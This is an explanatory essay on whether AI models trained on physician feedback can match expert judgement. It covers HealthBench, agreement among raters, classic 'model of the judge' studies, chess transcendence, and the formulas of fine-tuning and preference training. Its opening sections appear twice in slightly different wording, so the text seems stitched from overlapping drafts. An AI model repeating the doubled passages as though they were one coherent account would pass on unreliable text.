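# Can a model trained on expert feedback match the judgement of skilled professionals?

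## What expert feedback is and what matching a professional would mean

Expert feedback is the ratings, comparisons between answers, corrections, example answers and marking criteria that qualified professionals provide when a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) asks them to review a model's work. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pay doctors, lawyers and other professionals for this feedback and use it to train and test models. Professionals review far fewer cases than a model handles in use, so much of the value of their feedback depends on whether the model also judges well in cases that no professional has reviewed.

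OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) that more than 260 physicians across 60 countries and 26 medical specialties had reviewed over 700,000 example responses. It reported in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (July 2026) that more than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT. That is over 400 people a week for every response the physicians had reviewed.

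The doctors judge whether a response is accurate, clear, complete, suitably cautious and useful. They also point out where it misses context, sounds too confident or should have sent the person to a doctor. OpenAI says this feedback "becomes rubrics and evaluation criteria" that researchers use to measure the models. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for marking an answer to one question.

The reviews described so far are used to measure the model. Whether they also change it, and how, is harder to establish because OpenAI has worded the point differently each time. On 7 January 2026, OpenAI wrote in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) that the physician-led approach is "built directly into the model". A day later, it wrote in *Introducing OpenAI for Healthcare* (2026) that the doctors' feedback, then at 600,000 reviews, had "directly informed model training". In July it mentioned "dedicated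 training" for health conversations but presented the doctors' scenarios and rubrics as a way to measure progress. In September it wrote in *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) that the feedback "improves model behavior". None of these announcements names a training method, gives the share of reviews that went into training, or compares a model that learned from the reviews with one that did not. The wording is consistent with using the same rubrics for training and testing, but also with using them mostly for testing, so I can't say with any confidence which is the case.

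## What expert feedback is and what matching a professional would mean

Expert feedback consists of the ratings, comparisons between answers, corrections, example answers and marking criteria that qualified professionals provide when a developer of artificial intelligence (AI) asks them to review a model's work. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pay doctors, lawyers and other professionals for this feedback and use it to train and test models. Professionals review far fewer cases than a model handles in use, so much of the value of their feedback depends on whether the model also judges well in cases they have not reviewed.

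OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, has a programme in which physicians review example responses. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, June 2026) reported that more than 260 physicians across 60 countries and 26 medical specialties had reviewed over 700,000 responses. *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, July 2026) reported that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health questions. That is over 400 people a week for every response the physicians had reviewed.

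The doctors judge whether a response is accurate, clear, complete, suitably cautious and useful. They also point out where it misses context, sounds too confident or should have advised the person to see a doctor. OpenAI says this feedback "becomes rubrics and evaluation criteria" that researchers use to measure the models. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for marking an answer to one question.

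It is harder to establish whether the reviews also help train the model, rather than only measure it, and how, because OpenAI has described this differently each time. On 7 January 2026, in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), it wrote that the physician-led approach is "built directly into the model". A day later, in *Introducing OpenAI for Healthcare* (2026), it wrote that the doctors' feedback, then at 600,000 reviews, had "directly informed model training". In July OpenAI mentioned "dedicated training" for health conversations but presented the doctors' scenarios and rubrics as a way to measure progress. In September, in *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026), it wrote that the feedback "improves model behavior". OpenAI does not name a training method in any of these announcements, give the share of reviews that went into training,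 or compare a model that learned from the reviews with one that did not. Its wording is consistent with either using the same rubrics for training and testing or using them mostly for testing.

The gap affects how much the company's results can show. Many of the same doctors worked on HealthBench, OpenAI's main health test, as a company spokesperson told Becker's for *The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI*. If their preferences also shaped the training, a high score would partly reflect how well the model has learned this group's preferences. OpenAI also ran the tests behind its June claims in-house and has not published them for outside review, as Search Engine Journal noted in *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*.

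### How a review can reach the model

Suppose a 38-year-old woman tells a chatbot that her calf has ached since a hill run three days ago and asks how to stretch it.

The model that answers her first went through pretraining, in which its developers ran it over an enormous body of text and adjusted its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicted each next word well. Most of the information it can give about calf strains and blood clots comes from this stage. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of data or rewards, and the base model is the model before the fine-tuning being discussed.

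In supervised fine-tuning, a doctor writes a good reply to the runner, and training makes the model more likely to reproduce it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies itself, each receives a score, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

The doctor may not have time to score every reply, because reinforcement learning can use far more replies than any panel could read. With a rubric, the doctor writes the criteria for the runner's question once, and a second model, the grader, checks which of them each reply meets. The same rubric and grader can also test a finished model without training it.

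### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 distinct criteria, or just under ten per conversation, and 262 physicians helped to build it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The conversations have several turns and are in several languages. Some involve laypeople and others involve health workers. They cover seven themes, including emergencies, handling uncertainty and global health. OpenAI produced the conversations partly by generating them synthetically and partly by having people probe models for weaknesses, and it selected them for difficulty.

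The model under test is asked to give the best possible response to the user's last message, according to an OpenAI description quoted by HTN in *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then grades whether the response meets each criterion. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, so a response can lose points as well as gain them. The score is the total for the criteria met, divided by the highest possible total.

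For the runner, an invented rubric might give 8 points for naming the warning signs of a clot, 5 for asking about recent long journeys or hormonal contraception, and 3 for explaining rest and stretching in plain words. It might take away 7 for assuring her that nothing serious can be wrong. The maximum score is 16. A reply that names the warning signs and explains rest and stretching earns 11 of 16, or 69%. If it adds the false assurance, it drops to 4, or 25%.

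HealthBench scores depend on how well the grader, GPT-4.1, applies the physicians' criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) describes the data OpenAI used to check this, which consists of 60,896 verdicts of "met" or "not met" from 186 of the physicians, usually two to a case. GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, though they split on 22.5% of the cases. The check covered 34 criteria that recur across many conversations, so it is weaker evidence about the thousands of criteria that a physician wrote for a single conversation.

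### Knowledge and judgement

HealthBench was a response to a problem with older tests, many of which took multiple-choice questions from doctors' exams. Ethan Goh, who directs an AI evaluation group at Stanford, said in a comment published by Fierce Healthcare that those tests were saturated, with models scoring close to 100%. Such exams mostly test knowledge. In the runner's case, that means knowing what a deep vein thrombosis is (a blood clot in a deep vein, usually in the leg), that long flights and some contraceptive pills raise the risk, and what the guideline recommends when a doctor suspects one.

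The runner's message requires judgement before any of that becomes useful. She hasn't mentioned flights or pills. Somebody has to notice the omission, see that the answer may depend on it, decide how confidently to call this a strain from what she has said so far, and decide whether she should see a doctor today. OpenAI similarly describes good judgement in health as recognising when a question needs more context, explaining uncertainty without overstating confidence, and helping people understand when to seek care. Rebecca Soskin Hicks, a paediatrician who helps lead the company's physician network, contrasted textbook questions with situations that are "ambiguous, messy, noisy and underspecified" (Fierce Healthcare, *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*).

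A model can have the relevant knowledge and still make a poor judgement. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health feature, on 60 scenarios written by clinicians. In one asthma scenario, the system recognised early signs of respiratory distress but still advised waiting, according to dpa-AFX's *Independent Review Raises Safety Concerns Over ChatGPT Health Feature*. One scenario doesn't show how often this happens, but it shows why a test of recall would miss this kind of failure.

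Rubrics complicate the distinction. The criterion about long journeys turns a piece of judgement into something a grader can check, but the doctor who wrote it had already decided that journeys matter in this case. A model that earns those 5 points during training, over many scored replies, may have learned only what this rubric rewards. The points are better evidence of judgement on a held-out case, which the developers kept out of training and used only for testing. There the model has no rubric and has to come up with the question about journeys by itself.

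### Three meanings of "match"

Testing whether a model matches a professional requires a reference standard, which is the answer the test treats as correct. Three kinds of reference standard are in common use, and they support different claims.

- **Agreement:** the model reaches the verdict that experts reach on the same case.
- **Preference:** experts who compare answers like the model's at least as well as a colleague's.
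- **Outcome:** what later happens to the patient shows the model to be right as often as the professional.

Suppose five doctors read the runner's message. Four say she has strained a muscle and should rest it, and one wants a scan. One model agrees with the majority, replying in two sentences that she has probably strained the muscle and should rest. Another writes a warm, orderly page on calf injuries, with a plan for returning to running and a suggestion to book a physiotherapist. The doctors compare the replies side by side and rank this one highest, although none of them had thought of a physiotherapist. A third model bluntly tells her to have an ultrasound scan today, and the doctors rank it last because they find it alarmist. She has the scan, and it finds a clot. Nobody had asked her about recent travel, so they didn't know she had flown home from Singapore the week before.

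This case is not enough to show that the blunt model has the best judgement, because a model that sends every patient with a sore calf for a scan would also have been right. Outcomes are informative only over many patients, and only if needless scans are counted as well as clots. They also take a long time to arrive and depend on what patients do with the advice. These problems are a large part of why so many tests rely on expert opinion instead.

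HealthBench also measures agreement. It scores responses against criteria that doctors wrote, and its synthetic conversations have no patients whose later health could be checked. OpenAI's June comparison measured preference. In it, a panel of physicians rated the model's responses above those that other physicians had written with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. There is much less evidence on outcomes. *260 врачей из 60 стран проверили 600 тысяч ответов ChatGPT Health* (2026), published on the Russian technology site ixbt.com, distinguishes expert review of a model from clinical validation and found no published data on what happened to patients after they used ChatGPT Health. OpenAI does not train its foundation models on connected medical records or on the conversations that use them, so the product does not feed patient outcomes back into those models.

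The measures diverge in real studies too. Researchers at Stony Brook University compared discharge summaries written by a language model and by people for 60 hospital stays. Physician reviewers preferred the model's version in 95% of the stays, but the researchers found no statistically significant difference in how severe or harmful the errors were likely to be, according to UA.News' *In 95% of cases, doctors chose AI-generated discharge summaries*. With only 60 stays, the study could have missed a real difference, but the reviewers' preference does not show that the model's summaries were safer.

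A study of AMIE, an experimental medical system from Google, reported several of these measures separately. AMIE held written conversations with patients before a real appointment, and 98 people completed both. Libnanews' *AMIE* reports that clinicians gave feedback on 44 visits for which they had read the system's report beforehand, and that they found it helpful for preparing in 33 of them. This measures perceived usefulness, which is close to preference. The final diagnosis was first on AMIE's list in 56% of cases and among the first seven in 90%. These figures come closer to measuring correctness, although a final diagnosis is still partly a doctor's opinion. The study did not show that patients ended up in better health.

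### How new is a new case?

"Cases nobody reviewed" covers a wide range, and a model might do well at one end of it and badly at the other.

The mildest form of novelty is a new case of a familiar kind. For example, another runner writes in who is ten years older and has a problem with the other calf, but experts have already reviewed many cases like hers. Held-out conversations from the same collection as the training data test little beyond this kind of novelty.

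A familiar task is harder in a new setting. Suppose the runner asks the same question, but the model also has her medical record, with years of notes in which only one line, about a contraceptive pill, matters. OpenAI tested something similar by having physicians evaluate responses that drew on connected health records, for 27 clinical uses such as reviewing medication or preparing for a visit. Across 4,363 ratings, they rated 99.1% of responses safe. The figure is encouraging about the new setting, but it reflects doctors' opinions of the responses, and OpenAI did not report how the same doctors would have rated colleagues doing the same work.

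In other cases, the usual pattern misleads. An ache after a hill run nearly always means a strain, but this runner has a clot. More experience of ordinary calves may make the error more likely, in both people and models. In the test by Ramaswamy and colleagues, ChatGPT Health did well on plain emergencies such as stroke and less well on subtler ones. dpa-AFX reports that it was significantly more likely to play down symptoms when the scenario included a friend saying that nothing serious was wrong.

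Average scores hide this last kind of failure because misleading cases are rare. If 2 in every 100 such calves have a clot (an invented figure), a model that always answers "strain" is right 98 times in 100 but misses both clots, so it would score very well on a random sample. To find the fault, testers have to seek out cases with clots and report the results for them separately.

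## How far experts agree, and whether a model can do better than its teachers

A model trained on doctors' reviews learns from people who often disagree. The physicians who checked HealthBench's grader, for instance, split on 22.5% of cases. Whether a model trained on such verdicts can do better than the doctors who gave them depends on why they disagree. Random slips largely cancel out in training, but the model still learns mistakes that most doctors share.

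### Where the HealthBench physicians split

The 22.5% split rate overstates how well the physicians agreed, because people who answer at random also agree some of the time. The physicians answered "met" 77% of the time. Two people who answered "met" at random that often would agree on about 64.6% of cases, and the physicians agreed on 77.5%. Researchers often report agreement as kappa, which is the raters' improvement over chance divided by the largest improvement possible, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Here kappa is (77.5 − 64.6) ÷ (100 − 64.6), or roughly 0.36.

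Borgohain and Mariathas tried to find out what the physicians' verdicts and disagreements depend on. They used 29,511 cases, each with one criterion applied to one response in one conversation. Their statistical model divides the variance of the verdicts ("met" or "not met") into a part associated with the physician, a part associated with the criterion, and a remainder.

The physician's identity explains only 2.4% of the variance, so few of these doctors were consistently strict or lenient. Seven had unusual marking patterns, but leaving out their votes lowered the split rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The criterion explains 15.8%, because responses fail some criteria far more often than others. The other 81.8% depends on the particular case.

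Disagreement among the physicians accounts for only part of the 81.8%. The statistical model has no separate term for the case, so this remainder also includes variance that arises because some responses met their criterion and others plainly failed it. A rough calculation from the split rate puts disagreement within cases at around 60% of all the variance, which leaves about 22% for differences between responses that the physicians agreed on.

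The more useful finding is that physicians disagreed more often when information was missing. In a separate exercise, physicians had tagged many of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty in them. Some lacked context or contained ambiguous wording, which a further question could fix, and others were uncertain only because medicine has no settled answer. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases in the first group, 13.4% in the second, and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Missing information therefore multiplied the odds of a split by about 2.5, and medical ambiguity made no detectable difference.

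Suppose the runner with the sore calf turns out to have a small clot below the knee and asks whether she needs blood thinners. Doctors' practice varies on this, but they can still agree that a good reply tells her it varies. They may disagree more about replies to her original message, which leaves out the flight. One doctor may accept a reply that treats the calf as a strain because nothing in the message contradicts it, while another may fail it for not asking for more context. Doctors split most often on criteria about seeking context (30%), followed by criteria about referring people for emergency care (about 26%).

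The tags still explain only about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas also tried medical specialty, the wording of the criteria, the length of the response and numerical summaries of the text's meaning. None came close to predicting which cases physicians would disagree on.

One possible explanation for the disagreement is that doctors are inconsistent with themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists who looked at an atypical slide a second time repeated their own verdict only 53% of the time. Borgohain and Mariathas could not check this in HealthBench because no physician marked the same case twice. Also, 94.1% of cases had exactly two raters, so when raters disagreed, there was almost never a majority to suggest who was right.

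### When raters want different things

In mental health, by contrast, some raters were consistently stricter than others. For *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 model answers to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, psychosis and eating disorders. They practised with the scales together for 90 minutes, then separately scored every answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities.

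The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the answers. It ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 for a single rater, and by a common rule of thumb anything below 0.40 is poor. The lowest value was for "boundaries", meaning how clearly an answer stated the limits of an AI. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for boundaries. A more lenient colleague gave 170 answers a 4, and the first psychiatrist gave 163 of those a 2.

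The researchers then interviewed all three. The strict psychiatrist gave high marks only when an answer explicitly reminded users that they were talking to an AI, not a professional. The lenient one was satisfied if the answer did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. They disagreed because they want different things from a chatbot, not because either had misread the scale. Their marks average 3, a mark neither would give. A larger panel would produce a steadier average but would not settle which of them is right.

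Three people are too few to show how common such differences are among psychiatrists. The intraclass correlation also drops when the answers are much alike, or when one rater gives nearly everything the same mark, as happened here. Disagreement was marginally greater on hallucinations than on suicidal thoughts, although Jafari and colleagues stress that it was greatest on suicide and self-harm. In their figures, ratings lay 0.602 of a point from the average for answers about hallucinations, 0.598 for suicidal thoughts and 0.461 for ADHD, the lowest.

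The contrast with HealthBench is probably due largely to the question each group answered. The psychiatrists judged broad qualities, while the HealthBench physicians decided whether a response met a stated criterion. If the strict psychiatrist's rule became a criterion, such as "reminds the user that it is an AI", the lenient psychiatrist could apply it just as well, and the two would rarely disagree about whether a response met it. They would still disagree about whether the reminder matters, but that disagreement would arise when someone writes the rubric and assigns the points, so the split rate among the people applying it would not measure it.

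One doctor's answer can fall well short of another's criteria. In the Chinese benchmark *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), physicians at leading hospitals wrote answers to 285 cases, and other physicians marked the answers against 30 criteria per case. The answers met 34% of the criteria, or about 10 of the 30. The doctors did not necessarily reject the other 20, since 30 criteria cover more than many doctors would think to write down. The developers had also dropped cases on which models scored well. But a model trained to satisfy such a rubric would learn to write answers quite unlike a typical doctor's.

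Averaging helps a good deal when differences between raters are closer to noise. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), a study of simulated counselling in Japanese, reports that the reliability of a single expert was only 0.20 to 0.26 on four of five scales, compared with an estimated 0.79 to 0.84 for averaged ratings. The estimates for averaged ratings are rough because different experts rated different transcripts. On the remaining scale, reliability was 0.03 for one expert and still only 0.30 after averaging. More raters can't fix this, because the simulated clients offered so little resistance that the experts had few chances to see the skill being rated.

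High reliability means that another panel would probably give similar averages. It doesn't mean that the averages are correct.

### Independent and shared errors

Suppose three doctors judge a question with a right answer, such as whether the runner needs a scan today. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, so one doctor's error makes another's no more likely. All three are right in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51.2% of cases, and exactly two are right in 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 38.4%. The majority is therefore right 89.6% of the time, more often than any one doctor.

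Now suppose each doctor is still right 80% of the time, but all of them are wrong together on 10% of cases, perhaps because none of them thinks to ask about flights. An error that most experts make in the same direction is called a shared error. To reach 80% overall, each doctor must be right on 88.9% of the remaining cases. A majority of three is right on 96.6% of those, or about 87% of all cases. With more doctors, the figure approaches 90% but cannot exceed it.

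| | Independent errors only | All wrong together on 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| One doctor is right | 80% | 80% |
| Majority of three is right | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| Majority of five is right | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| Limit with ever more doctors | 100% | 90% |
| Two doctors give different answers | 32% | 18% |

The last row shows that agreement statistics can mislead. The doctors who share an error contradict each other much less often, so they look like the better panel, but their majority is wrong more often.

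For the same reason, HealthBench's split rate is weak evidence of how often its physicians were right. If every case had one correct verdict, a split rate of 22.5% would fit doctors who are each right 87% of the time and err independently. It would equally fit doctors who are each right 80% of the time and are all wrong together on 7% of cases.

Developers can get the benefit of a majority verdict without having three doctors judge every case. If a model learns from single verdicts on thousands of similar cases, the doctors' random mistakes tend to cancel out, and the model mainly learns what doctors usually decide. This requires the model to recognise which cases are similar in the ways that matter. The model also learns the errors that doctors share, because those don't cancel out.

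Disagreement among experts limits the score a model can get, even where it doesn't limit the model's judgement. A model that was always right would match one of these doctors, who are right 80% of the time, in only 80% of cases. Tested against the majority of three doctors with the shared error, it would score about 87%, and the panel would be wrong in every case marked against the model.

Comparing models with a panel's average can make them look like better judges than the experts, even when the evidence doesn't show that they are. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from AI, two experts rated 60 replies on three features. On one of them, whether a reply endorsed the user, the experts' agreement with each other (kappa) was only 0.40. Two language models acting as judges scored between 0.63 and 0.72 on all three features for agreement with the experts' average.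 Averaging removes some of each expert's quirks and makes a steadier target, so, as the study warns, these figures don't show that the models are better judges.

### Models of the judge

Long before language models, psychologists were testing whether a model of an expert's judgement could beat the expert. *Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) used the records of 861 psychiatric patients whom hospitals and clinics had diagnosed as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had judged how psychotic each patient was from the patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire.

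Without using the diagnoses, Goldberg fitted a formula, a weighted sum of the 11 scores, to match each psychologist's ratings as closely as possible. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical formula's had a correlation of 0.31. The formulas also generally did better than the psychologists when he fitted the formulas on a small set of patients and tested them on new ones.

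The formula can win because people are inconsistent. A tired psychologist may weigh the scores one way in the morning and another way in the afternoon, whereas the formula applies the same weights every time. It also loses something, namely any sound insight that a weighted sum can't express, such as a score that matters only when another is high. Goldberg used an equation that shows both effects:

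accuracy of the judge = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Rₑ measures how well the best weighted sum predicts the diagnoses, and Rₛ measures how well a weighted sum reproduces the judge's ratings. G measures how closely those two sums agree. C measures whether the judge's thinking is useful where no weighted sum captures it. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* explains that the formula is equivalent to a perfectly consistent judge, so Rₛ is 1. Its accuracy is then G × Rₑ.

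For the typical psychologist, removing the inconsistency adds G × Rₑ × (1 − Rₛ), or 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.23 = 0.07. Losing the insight subtracts 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 = 0.05. The net gain before rounding is just under 0.03, which is the difference between 0.28 and 0.31. The formula beats the expert only when the gain from removing the inconsistency is larger than the loss from removing the insight.

Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists did better than modelling a typical one. The average rating reached 0.35, while a formula fitted to that average reached only 0.33. Averaging had already removed much of the inconsistency, so fitting a formula removed little more and still left out the insight that the formula couldn't capture.

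In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) reported that 26 of Goldberg's 29 psychologists did worse than their own formulas. He argued that experts are good at knowing what information to look for but poor at combining it. In his view, a formula works well when someone has already chosen good pieces of information and each piece points the same way regardless of the others. For example, a higher exam score should count in an applicant's favour whatever their previous grades.

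One of his examples raises doubt about how much these formulas depend on the experts they copy. At the University of Oregon, an admissions committee's ratings of graduate students correlated 0.19 with the teaching staff's later ratings of them. An equally weighted sum of test scores, grades and the selectivity of the student's college correlated 0.48. Only 23 of the 111 students had usable committee ratings, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, if equal weights do this well, part of a copied formula's success may come from adding up sensible information in any reasonable way, and the expert's own weights may contribute little.

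Later results point the same way on average, but the gains over experts are small. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks, from forecasting share prices to judging the severity of heart failure. The formula's correlation with the right answer was 0.07 higher than the judge's on average. The gain was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, with a margin of error that includes zero. Kaufmann and Wittmann report that formulas did better in 42 of the 52 tasks, although the task-by-task values they list include 11 in which the formula did worse and six ties.

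In medicine the average gain was zero, but it rose to 0.35 when Kaufmann and Wittmann corrected a subset of the studies for measurement error and similar problems. Because the result depends so heavily on the correction, it only weakly supports either view of doctors.

These formulas also had an easier task than a chatbot, because they started from a short list of numbers that a person had already chosen. Weighing what the runner wrote more consistently would not reveal the flight she left out.

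### A chess model that outplayed its teachers

The nearest modern equivalent comes from chess. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small neural networks to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess. They trained each network only on games by players below a chosen rating, where a higher rating means a stronger player. The networks received the moves as text, without the rules or any indication of which players were stronger.

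Two networks, one trained on players rated up to 1000 and the other on players rated up to 1300, played at around 1500. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not play better than those players.

The improvement depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how a model picks among possible outputs. At a temperature of 1, it picks each move as often as it predicts the players would. Near zero, it nearly always picks the move with the highest predicted probability.

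In a position where 40% of players find the best move and the other 60% divide evenly among six blunders, a perfect imitator at a temperature of 1 plays the best move 40% of the time. At a temperature near zero, it plays the most common move every time, as if the players had voted, and here that is the best move. But if 45% of players make the same mistake and 40% find the best move, the imitator makes that mistake every time at a temperature near zero.

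Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their setting, imitation alone can't beat the best teacher. If a model reproduces the average behaviour of k experts whose average rewards are R₁ to Rₖ, its reward is (R₁ + … + Rₖ) ÷ k, which can't exceed the largest of those rewards. They also prove that a low enough temperature produces a better player when a single expert knows the right answer but sometimes slips at random, or when each expert in a group is reliable on some positions and guesses on the rest.

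The experiments fit this explanation. For the network trained on games by players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. The benefit seems to come mostly from avoiding blunders at a few important moments.

Zhang and colleagues think the 1500 network failed because its teachers' moves varied too little. The stronger players' moves did vary less in common positions. The researchers suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated one who makes random mistakes, but that the same is not true of 1500- and 2000-rated players. If so, 1500-rated players all lack much of what separates them from 2000-rated players, and combining their moves will not make up for it.

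This makes the result harder to apply to medicine than its headline suggests. Developers recruit qualified specialists, who presumably make fewer mistakes than weak chess players, and the mistakes they do make may be mostly shared. But the disagreements between doctors in HealthBench suggest that their verdicts still contain a fair amount of noise to remove. Zhang and colleagues say the effect is not evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

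In a follow-up paper, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe two ways a model might surpass its teachers besides removing their random errors. In skill selection, the model relies on whichever expert is good at the question in hand, as it might if it learned skin conditions from dermatologists and heart conditions from cardiologists. In skill generalization, it combines what different experts know to answer a question that none of them could. The researchers tested these ideas with simulated experts and found that several kinds of diversity in the training data helped.

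### When the experts are wrong together

In Goldberg's study, the average judgement of all 29 psychologists had a correlation of 0.35 with the diagnoses. A formula fitted directly to the diagnoses, using the same 11 scores, reached 0.46. The scores therefore contained information that the psychologists as a group did not use well, and a model that only copied their judgement could not recover it.

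Dawes describes a study of Hodgkin's disease in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients, recorded the features they saw, and rated the overall severity of each biopsy. The ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients lived. But the features the doctors recorded did predict survival when the researcher, Hillel Einhorn, fitted a formula to the survival times. Kaufmann and Wittmann include the same study in their analysis, where a formula fitted to the doctors' ratings did no better than the doctors (a difference of −0.01). The formula made the ratings more consistent, but that could not help because the ratings had so little to do with survival.

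Radiologists grade arthritis of the knee from X-rays on a standard scale. Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than white patients, and the standard grades account for 9% of the gap. In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations*, Emma Pierson and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network on knee X-rays to predict the pain patients reported instead of the radiologist's grade. The network's predictions accounted for 43% of the gap.

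The X-rays evidently contained signs related to pain that the scale misses. Other radiologists using the same scale would probably have missed them too, so a network would have been unlikely to learn them from the grades. The researchers also found that the improvement depended on the diversity of patients in the training data. The study did not identify which features of the knee are responsible, and it covers only one measurement, which is much narrower than the advice a doctor gives.

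Outcomes are often unavailable, and a cheaper remedy is to get better verdicts from experts. Jonathan Krause and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Grader Variability and the Importance of Reference Standards for Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a study of eye damage caused by diabetes. Retinal specialists graded photographs of the eye separately and then discussed their differences until they agreed, a process called adjudication. The researchers compared these verdicts with a majority vote of ophthalmologists who had not discussed the images. The majority vote identified 83.8% of the eyes that the specialists judged to have moderate or worse disease. Discrepancies arose most often because the ophthalmologists had missed microaneurysms, tiny bulges in the blood vessels.

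A majority vote can't correct an oversight that most voters make, but during discussion one specialist who spots a microaneurysm can point it out to the others. Krause and colleagues tuned their algorithm on a small set of images adjudicated this way and also gave it sharper photographs. It then caught 97.1% of the eyes with moderate or worse disease, though it raised more false alarms than the majority vote did. Because they made both changes at once, the improvement is not all due to adjudication. Discussion also can't correct a mistaken belief that all the specialists share, because none of them will see the problem.

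Training on outcomes can produce the same blind spot. A hospital's records show a clot only if somebody ordered a scan. If doctors rarely suspect a clot in runners with sore calves, few of those runners get scans, and the missed clots are recorded as strains. These records look like outcomes, but a model trained on them would learn the doctors' mistake. To avoid this, researchers would need to scan some patients whom nobody suspected of having a clot, or follow all the patients long enough for missed clots to be discovered.

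## How expert feedback is turned into a training signal

Training adjusts a model's parameters to make some number larger or smaller, so a doctor's opinion can change the model only after someone converts it into numbers. How much of the opinion is lost depends on what the developer asks the doctor to do, which may be to write an answer, choose between two answers, write a rubric or edit a draft.

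### Written answers

When a doctor writes a reply for the runner with the sore calf, supervised fine-tuning trains the model on it by reducing a number called the loss:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log π(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here n is the number of examples, xᵢ is a question, yᵢ is the doctor's answer to it, and π(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability that the model would produce exactly that answer. Σ means the sum over all n examples. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so each token of the doctor's answer adds its own amount to the loss. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and one to which it gave 0.05 adds 3.0. Training therefore adjusts the model most strongly on the tokens in the doctor's answer to which it had given a low probability.

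The formula doesn't include the doctor's reasons for writing the reply. A question about recent flights and an unusual greeting count in the same way, although only the question could save the runner's life. The doctor probably also considered reassuring her and decided against it, but the data don't record that decision. The loss also gives no credit for a different reply that the doctor would have thought just as good.

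Expert answers are expensive, so developers often use another model's answers instead. Google did this for the text training of its medical models, according to *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025). It sampled answers from a larger "teacher" model, including answers to about 200,000 questions that the teacher had also generated. Training works much the same way as it does with expert answers, but it can pass on only the medical judgement the teacher already had.

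### Choices between two answers

A doctor can usually compare two replies faster than write one. To turn the choice into a number, developers often use the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that each reply has a hidden score r and that the doctor is more likely to pick the reply with the higher score:

P(doctor prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(d) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−d))

The function σ turns the difference d into a probability. Replies with equal scores each win half the time, a reply 1 point ahead wins 73% of the time, and one 2 points ahead wins 88%. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give scores that make the doctors' choices as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to write replies that get high scores from the reward model.

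Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the reward model and trains the chatbot on the choices themselves. If the doctor preferred A to B in answer to question x, then

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(A | x) ÷ π₀(A | x)) − log(π(B | x) ÷ π₀(B | x))])

where π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the model from before training, and β is a setting that the developer chooses. The loss falls as A becomes more likely and B less likely than they were at the start. With β at 0.1, doubling the probability of A and halving that of B raises the value of σ only from 0.50 to 0.53, so training keeps pushing. With a larger β, smaller changes are enough.

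Both formulas use only which reply the doctor preferred. A doctor who thinks both replies are dangerous and picks the less dangerous one produces the same data as a doctor choosing between two excellent replies. The formulas also leave out how strong the preference was, though a model can recover some of this from many similar pairs, because most votes go the same way when preferences are strong.

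More importantly, the comparison doesn't record why the doctor preferred one answer. Suppose the doctor picks A because it names the warning signs of a clot, but A is also longer and has neater headings. One choice can't show which of these mattered. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that reward models trained on preferences tend to pick up features such as length and formatting, and need large numbers of comparisons.

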